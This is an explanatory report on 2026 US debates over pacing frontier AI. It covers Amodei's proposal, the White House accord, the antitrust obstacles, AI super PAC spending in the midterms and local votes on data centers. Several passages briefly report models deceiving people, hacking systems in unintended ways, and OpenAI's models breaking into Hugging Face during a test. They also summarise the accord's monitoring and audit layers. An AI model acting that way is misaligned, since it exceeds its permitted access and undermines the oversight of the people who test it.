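1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
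2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would need government help because of legal obstacles.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators allow a company that slows down to prove it to its rivals, who would otherwise have reason to suspect cheating.

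Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people significantly, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He argued that current models do show these behaviors, and that another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. His argument answers the usual complaint that advocates of a pause never explain what they would do with it. It also means that the value of a slowdown depends on companies using the time for safety research, which a limit on speed cannot guarantee.

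### Agreement without a method

The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI posted on X that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Software developer Reece (2026) reproduces the reply in the blog post *Pacing the frontier* and remarks that the two men rarely agree on much. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the idea.

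These were bigger concessions than most of the signatures on the 2023 letters, because the men who made them were now competing to build the models in question. But they had not agreed on how to measure the pace of AI, how fast would be too fast, or who would enforce a limit. Altman's one concrete promise was about a step that does not change a company's speed. On September 17, Grech (2026) pointed out in a personal blog post, *Dario Is Right*, that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position after Trump attacked it.

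### Washington's reply

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had argued for preempting state AI laws, replied on X that the companies were free to slow down by themselves. Any one company is, but Sacks left out what happens to it if its competitors don't slow down too, which was Amodei's reason for asking governments to help.

Trump was more hostile. While in Ireland, he rejected the proposal as an advantage for China and blamed unnamed "negative forces", according to Grech's chronology. On September 14 he called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Republicans who already distrusted the companies' motives now had the president publicly agreeing with them. The same day, *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, mocked Amodei as the country's most annoying chief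 executive.

Democrats were more receptive to binding rules, as Sanders, an independent who votes with them, had been in June. But Congress did nothing before the election. The FRONTIER Act, which included an emergency power to suspend work on a model, was already before the House but did not reach the floor. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the industry's warnings on September 15 as running into "political intransigence".

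On September 29 Trump brought the companies to the White House to sign an accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page text asks frontier companies for four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use, including for dangerous skills and unintended hacking
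- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. The measures are voluntary for now, but the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn them into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and compared it to a constitution, in remarks reported by The Guardian and included in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). Basu (2026) was less impressed, and in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

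The accord was still a noticeable change from two weeks earlier, when Trump had called the premise of the pacing proposal a conspiracy. The text he signed includes a clause telling companies to stop their models from hacking systems in unintended ways. This closely matches the behavior that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed from their own tests, so those incidents seem to have influenced the text, though they did not persuade him to accept a limit on the speed of AI development.

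### Renaming AI

Trump signed an executive order the same day telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents but leaves existing laws unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

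The order has no direct effect on safety, but it gives a new meaning to a word that critics of the industry were already using. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence concerned systems that did not yet exist. If officials use nearly the same word for a chatbot that millions of people already have on their phones, a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds absurd. A future law that uses the term would need to define it carefully to avoid covering every AI system or none.

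The government's new website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents AI development as a race that the country intends to win. This framing makes slowing down look like losing before anyone discusses how dangerous the models are. The name could also backfire, since "super intelligence" sounds more alarming than "artificial intelligence" to people already uneasy about AI.

### From September's plan to a speed limit

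Amodei returned to the subject on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally. The law would set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas.

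The most specific part of the proposal is the speed limit, which would require a company that trains a model that advances the frontier to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait experimentally, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

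Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days and must wait after training each one before starting work on the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12 percent, a 60-day wait by 50 percent, and a 90-day wait by 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. This rule is easier to check than a limit on capability, because an evaluator inside the company can see when training ended and when researchers began using the model. But a company could weaken the rule by claiming that a new model did not advance the frontier.

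Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its work on alignment, which is how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in six weeks.

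By early December the three steps of the September plan had made very uneven progress.

| Step | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic had begun working with them; OpenAI had promised to; the accord asked for outside auditors or evaluators but made nobody accept them |
| Coordination among companies in democracies | Six companies had agreed to discuss safety standards; they had not agreed on any limit to speed |
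| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The White House had taken steps toward an incident reporting hotline with China |

### The obstacles

Several critics distrusted the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown tends to help whoever is ahead. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also saw a commercial motive, since spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best way to sell AI.

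These suspicions are reasonable, but they do not support the government's response. Someone who distrusts AI companies should want outsiders to set and enforce the rules, as Karpf does, but Trump attacked the companies' proposal and then told them to police themselves. The companies' commercial motive also has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence of sincerity, though the company itself chose the length and reported the delay.

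Rivalry with China is a more serious obstacle. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defended Trump's instincts. The basic argument is that if the United States leads by six months and slows down for two years while China does not, China will be ahead for most of that time. Amodei's answer is to keep restricting exports to China while seeking an agreement with its government. That could protect a short slowdown, such as a 14-day wait, but it is less convincing for the extra year or two he hoped for in September, unless China also slows down or the export restrictions work extremely well.

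Some of Amodei's critics think he is too relaxed about this. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. He thinks the American lead is far too short for that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate. If talks fail, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allows. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Both accept that China matters, and they disagree mostly about how much time safety research needs, which nobody can reliably estimate.

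Antitrust law creates a narrower problem. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because consumers then get less choice and pay more. An agreement among AI companies to delay new models could look very similar, even if its purpose is safety. Before the September dispute, Lawfare published an analysis arguing that a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the form of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust problems.

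On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported that month. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make companies less afraid of the government, but private customers could still sue.

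Antitrust law therefore gives companies good reason to hesitate but does little to justify a refusal by the government. Each company can slow down on its own, and Congress can order all of them to. The law mainly blocks companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down. If no company was willing to go first, Sacks's reply left them with something close to that option.

The election calendar explains Congress's behavior better than Trump's. Amodei published his essay 52 days before the election, far too late for a disputed bill to pass both chambers. Members also had little reason to take a side on a new question when campaign groups might punish them for it. Trump could issue orders at any time, and he signed one about AI's name. By the time Amodei published his second essay, which he wrote as advice to legislators, the election had changed the prospects for a federal law.

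Economic dependence on AI investment probably made politicians more cautious about slowing AI, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other factors. The DeepSeek panic of January 2025 had shown how quickly markets react to doubts about future AI spending, and a president would not want to cause a similar panic weeks before an election. But investors do not seem to punish every sign of caution by AI companies. Parekh reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait. A delay at one company threatens chipmakers and data center builders much less than an industry-wide slowdown would, so the rise is more reassuring to investors in Anthropic than to anyone else.

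Public opposition does not appear to have been a major obstacle to the proposal. In one poll, 68 percent of respondents backed a bill to slow AI. The figure doesn't show how much the issue mattered to them, and support could fall if the question mentioned China or the cost to the economy. Still, it suggests that Trump was not simply following voters when he rejected the idea.

### What social media made worse

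Social media probably did the most damage to trust, though it did not create the rivalry with China, the antitrust laws or the election date. Altman and Musk could endorse a slowdown in a few words on X without giving anything up or explaining what they meant. Critics then had reason to wonder whether the two men were serious, and their silence after Trump's attack made their support look even weaker.

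It also sped up the formation of party positions. Before September, few voters could have had a view on embedded evaluators or waiting periods. Within two days, Trump had told his supporters in posts that the whole subject was a conspiracy, before most of them could have learned what the proposal contained. A Republican who liked the idea of outside evaluators now had to contradict the president to say so. Presidents gave such cues in speeches long before social media, but a speech by Trump would have come later and probably with more explanation from his advisers.

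Executives who wanted to reassure the public that they took the danger seriously supported one another in public replies, and the plaintiffs in the antitrust suit treated that support as evidence of an illegal agreement. The companies' lawyers may well advise executives to say less next time, even when agreement among rivals is what the public most needs to hear about.

None of this shows that engagement ranking changed the outcome. Amodei published on his own website, and newspapers covered both him and the president, whose words would have reached most voters anyway. Speed also had one benefit, since rival companies took a common position within hours, and legislators who want to hold them to it can cite their statements.

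### Was the refusal justified?

The best case for refusing starts with the fact that, in September, nobody had shown how to measure the pace of AI across companies. A badly designed limit could have protected the leading company, delayed useful medicines and software, and helped China, all for an uncertain gain in safety. Congress would have had trouble correcting such a law. The government had also removed two specific models within days in June, and if officials can stop a dangerous model when they find one, they may not need to slow down every model in advance. Companies that believed in pacing could begin alone, as Anthropic did.

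That case depends on officials finding the danger in time. The June order offers the government access to finished models shortly before their release, and only if the developer agrees. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a review before release could have come too late. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei claims, officials will have less time to examine each model, and the models will be harder to understand. Collingridge's warning about waiting until control is difficult is especially relevant here because the industry is adding investors and customers every month.

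The refusal also goes further than its reasons justify. The arguments about China and measurement count against a long slowdown or a strict limit on capabilities, but not against requiring embedded evaluators, incident reports or a published standard for withdrawing a model. None of these requirements would take away much of the United States' lead, and they would produce the evidence needed to decide whether a limit on speed is worthwhile. Trump had good reasons to reject an undefined speed limit in September, but much weaker reasons to keep the use of embedded evaluators voluntary.

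## Campaign money from the crypto and AI industries

Companies on both sides of the argument about AI regulation also funded election campaigns. White reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that cryptocurrency and AI groups spent about $250 million on the 2026 congressional elections. The side they backed lost nine of the twelve close races decided by the morning after the vote. But a group can influence a legislature without winning many elections, and the crypto industry had apparently done so two years earlier.

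### How one attack can influence many legislators

If a legislator writes a rule that an industry dislikes and then faces $10 million of hostile advertising, colleagues considering similar rules may decide against them. The industry then saves the cost of attacking those colleagues. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, says that super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians".

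The threat of a campaign attack falls mostly on the first legislator to sponsor a rule. In a hypothetical case, twenty legislators favor a testing rule, and an industry group can afford one serious attack, which would cut its target's chance of reelection from 90 to 60 percent. A legislator who sponsors the rule alone loses 30 percentage points. If all twenty sponsor it together, each has a one-in-twenty chance of being the target and loses 1.5 points on average. Most of them might accept that smaller risk, but someone still has to go first by writing the bill.

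The ads do not have to mention the industry. They are meant to defeat the candidate, so they use whatever voters dislike most. Other politicians can find out from public filings who paid for them. The spending can influence these politicians even without proof that the ads decided the race, as long as they think the same thing could happen to them.

This makes deterrence hard to measure. If it works, the evidence is a bill that nobody wrote.

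### Crypto after the collapse of FTX

FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the biggest political donors that year, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Federal regulators sued several other crypto companies in 2023.

The surviving companies instead built a super PAC called Fairshake, funded mainly by the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and two affiliates spent about $130 million on congressional races in 2024.

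An early target of Fairshake was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. She had said fairly little about crypto, though she was an ally of Elizabeth Warren, the industry's best-known critic in the Senate. Before the March primary, Fairshake spent about $10 million on ads that accused Porter of taking corporate money and did not mention crypto. California advances the top two primary candidates regardless of party, and Porter finished third with about 15 percent, behind the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Steve Garvey, who each had about 32 percent.

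The ads probably made Porter's defeat worse, but she might well have lost without them. She finished 16 points behind Garvey, which is a lot to attribute to one group's advertising. Polls in January had shown the two competing for second place, but Schiff, who preferred a Republican opponent in November, then spent millions on ads that raised Garvey's profile among Republican voters.

Politicians seem to have drawn a simpler conclusion. When Porter ran for governor, Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* described her as one of Fairshake's biggest victims and suggested she was seeking a truce.

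Fairshake spent about $40 million in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democratic chair of the Senate Banking Committee, more than it spent on any other target. It announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (quoted in White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026). Brown lost by less than 4 points in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11, so the Democrats' weakness in Ohio could explain his defeat without any crypto money.

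### What the money can explain about the GENIUS Act

In July 2025 Congress enacted the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency. It covers stablecoins, digital tokens that a company promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The company must hold at least a dollar of cash or similarly safe assets for every dollar of tokens, and report its reserves every month. These are real safety requirements, but the act also gave the industry the legal approval it had wanted. The act would not have prevented the fraud at FTX, an exchange that misused customers' deposits.

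Trump's victory and Republican control of Congress explain much of the bill's success. But the Senate vote was 68 to 30, and to reach 60 votes, supporters needed some of the 18 Democrats who voted yes. By then, Fairshake had announced that it had over $100 million for the 2026 elections.

Two of those Democrats, Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, had each benefited from about $10 million in Fairshake spending. Their votes are weak evidence of influence, because candidates whom a group backs for being friendly will vote its way even if the money changes nobody's mind. Gallego also joined other Democrats in blocking the bill in May 2025 until negotiators changed it, which does not suggest that he feared the industry.

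A House committee approved a stablecoin bill in 2023, before Fairshake spent anything on the 2024 elections. Congress might therefore have passed some version anyway, as with the drug law of 1938. The money more plausibly explains why so many Democrats supported it. In May 2024, less than three months after Porter's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for a broader crypto bill. That timing is consistent with deterrence, but some of them had constituents who owned crypto, and others may have liked the bill.

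### Who pays the AI groups

AI investors adopted Fairshake's method in August 2025, when they launched Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a very large sum, punishing opponents and rewarding allies in both parties. Transformer credited the new group partly to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's political strategist, who had worked for the crypto industry.

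Other groups formed to oppose it. The table draws on *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026), and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026).

| Group | Main donors | Aim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Light regulation under one federal law that overrides state laws | More than $140 million raised by October 2026 |
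| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit; Anthropic employees; undisclosed donors | Binding safety rules for frontier AI | $80 million raised by the nonprofit by June 2026, according to its organizers |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make support from the AI industry a liability for candidates | $1.2 million announced by Guardrails Alliance for its first general-election ads |

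Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so they can seek allies whichever party wins. Tomorrow Together, led by veterans of Democratic politics, wants Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry.

Anthropic said that its donations to the nonprofit Public First Action could not be used on elections, but they can still increase how much the group may spend on campaigns. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that such a nonprofit may not make campaigning its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on campaigns. If the nonprofit spends Anthropic's $40 million on other work, it can spend nearly $40 million of other donors' money on campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own, according to Sledge.

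Donors to both large networks would benefit from the policies they support. OpenAI's investors would avoid the cost of complying with state laws. Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require, so new rules might cost it less than they cost its competitors. Citation Needed's *Public First* mentions critics who suspect Anthropic of self-interest. A commercial motive does not make either policy wrong, but it is a reason not to treat Public First as a neutral charity or Leading the Future as a neutral defender of innovation.

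The companies' employees do not always agree with their leaders. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI workers' own donations went to the same side as Anthropic's. The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). After pressure from employees, documented in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second half.

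### What the ads were about, and who paid for them

Many of the ads were not about AI. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts. Democratic primary voters were more likely to care about his work there than about how quickly AI companies report incidents. Bores said he had left Palantir because of those contracts.

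In a similar case in Colorado, the nonprofit Public First supported state representative Manny Rutinel in the Democratic primary for the 8th congressional district by sending $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that exists to elect Latino candidates. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reported that neither group disclosed the arrangement before he won. Voters could see that a Latino group was paying for ads, but not that an AI group had given it the money. Transformer receives funding from AI safety donors, so it had no obvious motive to embarrass Public First.

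Immigration was also a major subject of that primary. Super PACs may not coordinate with candidates in private, so campaigns publish instructions on their websites, a practice known as redboxing. Kiowa County Press' *How mysterious super PACs and ‘redboxing’ are influencing Colorado’s Democratic primaries* quotes Rutinel's page, where his campaign asked for every video to mention his opponent's vote on ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

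Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million of its spending through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules by hiding who ultimately received the money.

The public therefore knows more about Leading the Future's donors than about the companies it paid. Public First's nonprofit does not have to name its donors. In June 2026, Anthropic's disclosed donation was only a quarter of the $80 million the nonprofit said it had raised. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argued that this secrecy undermines Public First's complaint that Leading the Future hides its aims.

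### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. His main opponent in the Democratic primary was Micah Lasher, a state legislator who had worked for the retiring congressman. In January 2026, when Leading the Future had spent only $118,350 against Bores, bettors on Polymarket put Lasher's chance of winning at 47 percent and Bores's at 31 percent.

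By the June 23 primary, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores, and groups that favor regulation had spent $19 million for him. Other counts are lower because they include fewer groups. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts Public First's share at about $15 million. The Intercept counted $21.3 million from Leading the Future and Public First together, excluding their allies.

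Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. The outside money on the two sides was almost equal. Bores had $19 million of support, while Lasher benefited from $8 million of attacks on Bores and a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The early odds also favored Lasher before most of the money arrived, so the attacks may not have decided the race.

The AI groups may have partly cancelled each other out. Bores argued in an interview with The Intercept that the money had drawn more attention to AI, and Transformer had suggested in January that the attacks might help him stand out in a crowded race. No poll or experiment separates these effects, so the election result cannot show how much the attacks affected his vote.

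Leading the Future defeated Bores, the author of an AI law, but the congressional nomination went to Lasher, who also supported regulating AI. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. On election night, he told the companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

### The November results

By one count, AI super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 congressional elections. Gage divides this into $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that favor stronger rules. These labels are imperfect because Anthropic is also part of the industry. More than two-fifths of the $44.4 million went to Bores.

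White's tracker, which Stan cites, shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage used Transformer's tracker, which includes filings through November 6. The two trackers probably differ in which groups they count as AI groups. For example, a crypto billionaire funds You Can Push Back, but the group works mainly for AI regulation.

Both totals cover only spending for or against candidates. They exclude spending on staff, general advertising and payments to affiliated nonprofits. This helps explain how Leading the Future could raise so much, report so little spending on candidates, and finish with just over $20 million left. Its fundraising total may also include pledges that donors did not pay.

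The table shows some of the most closely watched November races. The sums come from White, Gage, Stan and Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* and include money spent in primaries.

| Race | Money from AI groups | November result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $3.2 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
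| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Arizona 1st | Leading the Future: $600,000 for Jay Feely (R); Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Feely lost |
| California 34th | Leading the Future backed Jimmy Gomez (D); Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Gomez lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First backed Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
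| Colorado 8th | Public First: $2 million for Manny Rutinel (D) and $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI conservative group: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

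Estimates for South Carolina differ because they use different methods. Federal filings in Transformer's tracker show $3.2 million, White counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money including the primary runoff, and press reports put the total at $4.8 million.

Gage reports that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it chose, those of Graham, Flint and Buckhout. Feely and Gomez, whom it also backed, lost too. But Moskowitz, another candidate it supported, won a seat that Gage does not class as safe. The network did badly in close races on any of these counts, though whether it "lost every race" depends on which races are counted.

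### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake announced after the election that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White's breakdown shows that most of its wins came in races where its candidate was the clear or likely favorite. It won all 74 of those races but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. (These add up to 92 races rather than 93, which does not affect the comparison.) About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

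A group can raise its win rate by giving modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, 27 of whom already had at least a 90 percent chance of winning. Leading the Future did the same in the March 2026 Texas primaries, spending about $1.3 million on two Trump-endorsed Republicans who both won easily. Public First had fewer wins to claim because its three Texas candidates were in closer races and all had to go to runoffs, but its support was more likely to affect the results.

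Money spent on safe seats can buy goodwill, and a long list of victories may impress a politician with no settled view on AI. But victories in safe seats are almost no evidence that the ads persuaded voters.

A national swing toward one party also distorts the record. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in November, which made groups that had opposed Republicans look very effective. Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with defeating all 11 of their general-election targets. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so the targets were 10 people, nine of them Republicans. The swing could explain all nine Republican losses, but not that of Gomez, a Democrat who lost to a democratic socialist.

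Party explains the results of Public First's candidates much better than AI money does. The network supported candidates of both parties for the same reason, but of those Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat the Republican supported by Public First.

Sherrod Brown's 2024 and 2026 Senate campaigns in Ohio support the same conclusion. He lost in 2024, a good year for Republicans. He won back a Senate seat in 2026, a good year for Democrats, although crypto groups spent $64 million against him, far more than in 2024.

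### Whether lawmakers are still afraid

White argues that Fairshake's leverage depends on fear and that Brown's return has given legislators much less reason to be afraid. In 2024 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". White's argument is reasonable, but Brown was already famous in Ohio. A state legislator running for Congress for the first time could not easily withstand even a tenth of that advertising, and many politicians would rather avoid such a campaign even if they expected to win.

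Leading the Future did not pursue its threat very aggressively after the Bores primary. The Intercept found that by late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told the publication that the industry had noticed how unpopular it had become, mainly because of data centers and jobs. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Guardrails Alliance wants candidates to lose votes if they accept the industry's help, which would make that help a poor reward.

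The attacks also don't seem to have stopped legislators from regulating AI. Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier safety law 13 days after Bores lost, and two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act 17 days after that.

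## How data centers made AI an election issue in 2026

The super PACs funded by AI companies and investors mostly ran ads about subjects other than AI, but many candidates ran ads about data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Hardly any voters named AI or data centers as their top issue. Yet when towns and counties voted on data center questions on November 3, the side that wanted limits won almost every time.

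### Power bills, water and tax breaks

A large data center can use as much electricity as a city. If a utility has to build lines or power plants to serve it, regulators may let the utility recover the cost from all its customers. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, holds auctions that pay power plants in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor estimated in 2025 that existing and planned data centers had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of these payments for a single year. Growing demand does not always raise prices, because it also lets a utility spread its fixed costs over more sales. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that prices tended to rise less between 2019 and 2024 in states where demand grew faster.

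Most voters could judge how data centers affected electricity prices only from their own bills. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a Consumer Reports finding that roughly 80 percent of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their electric bill had gone up. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electric bills.

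Residents also worried about water, land, and noise from cooling systems and generators (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Developers can offer a town construction jobs, investment, and property tax revenue, but many states exempt the equipment from sales tax, and a finished data center employs few people for its size. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups describe the buildings as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Telling them that data centers support GPS and Netflix did little to persuade them, because some replied that those already worked fine.

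### How local opposition organized

Opponents of data centers were fighting individual projects long before the 2026 campaign. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces part of the opposition to Black environmental organizers who had worked on the issue for years. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, counted 142 activist groups in 24 states by early 2025 and estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects in two years.

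Many groups used Facebook pages and online petitions, so one resident who had read a zoning notice could warn the whole town. Social media probably made organizing easier and helped towns copy one another's tactics. Nobody seems to have measured how much difference it made, or whether engagement ranking had any effect that an email list would not have had. Ranking may have mattered little, because people who join a group about a nearby project already have a reason to care.

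Some of the most important organizing happened offline. In February 2026 the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and residents collected enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still rejected the rezonings in November. Resentment of the council may partly explain the result. In a national survey by TrueDot.ai that Lundry cites, 28 percent of voters said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23 percent said the facilities themselves had.

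### The local results

Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped the industry. The approved measures included five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

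Lundry, who built a website to track the measures, counts 46 wins out of 47. His count differs from Ballotpedia's partly because he lists seven moratoriums in Maine and Ballotpedia lists three. His breakdown shows that the type of measure mattered.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
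| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size, often 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
| General procedure that does not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Financial guarantee from developers that want a tax break | 1 | 87% |

The procedural measures received much less support than the others, only 57 percent even excluding Harwood. A law requiring companies to test AI models is also procedural, so its supporters cannot assume it would do as well as a ban on a building that voters can picture.

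Local votes tend to happen where opponents are already strong, so these towns are not a representative sample of the country. But the NBC News and CBS News exit polls both found that 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their own community. In the CBS poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans were opposed. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the local votes.

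Voters can oppose a nearby data center without opposing AI, or even data centers in general. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 65 percent opposed one in their own town. In an October CNBC poll, nearly 55 percent of supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, but only 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of home, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

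### What candidates did with the issue

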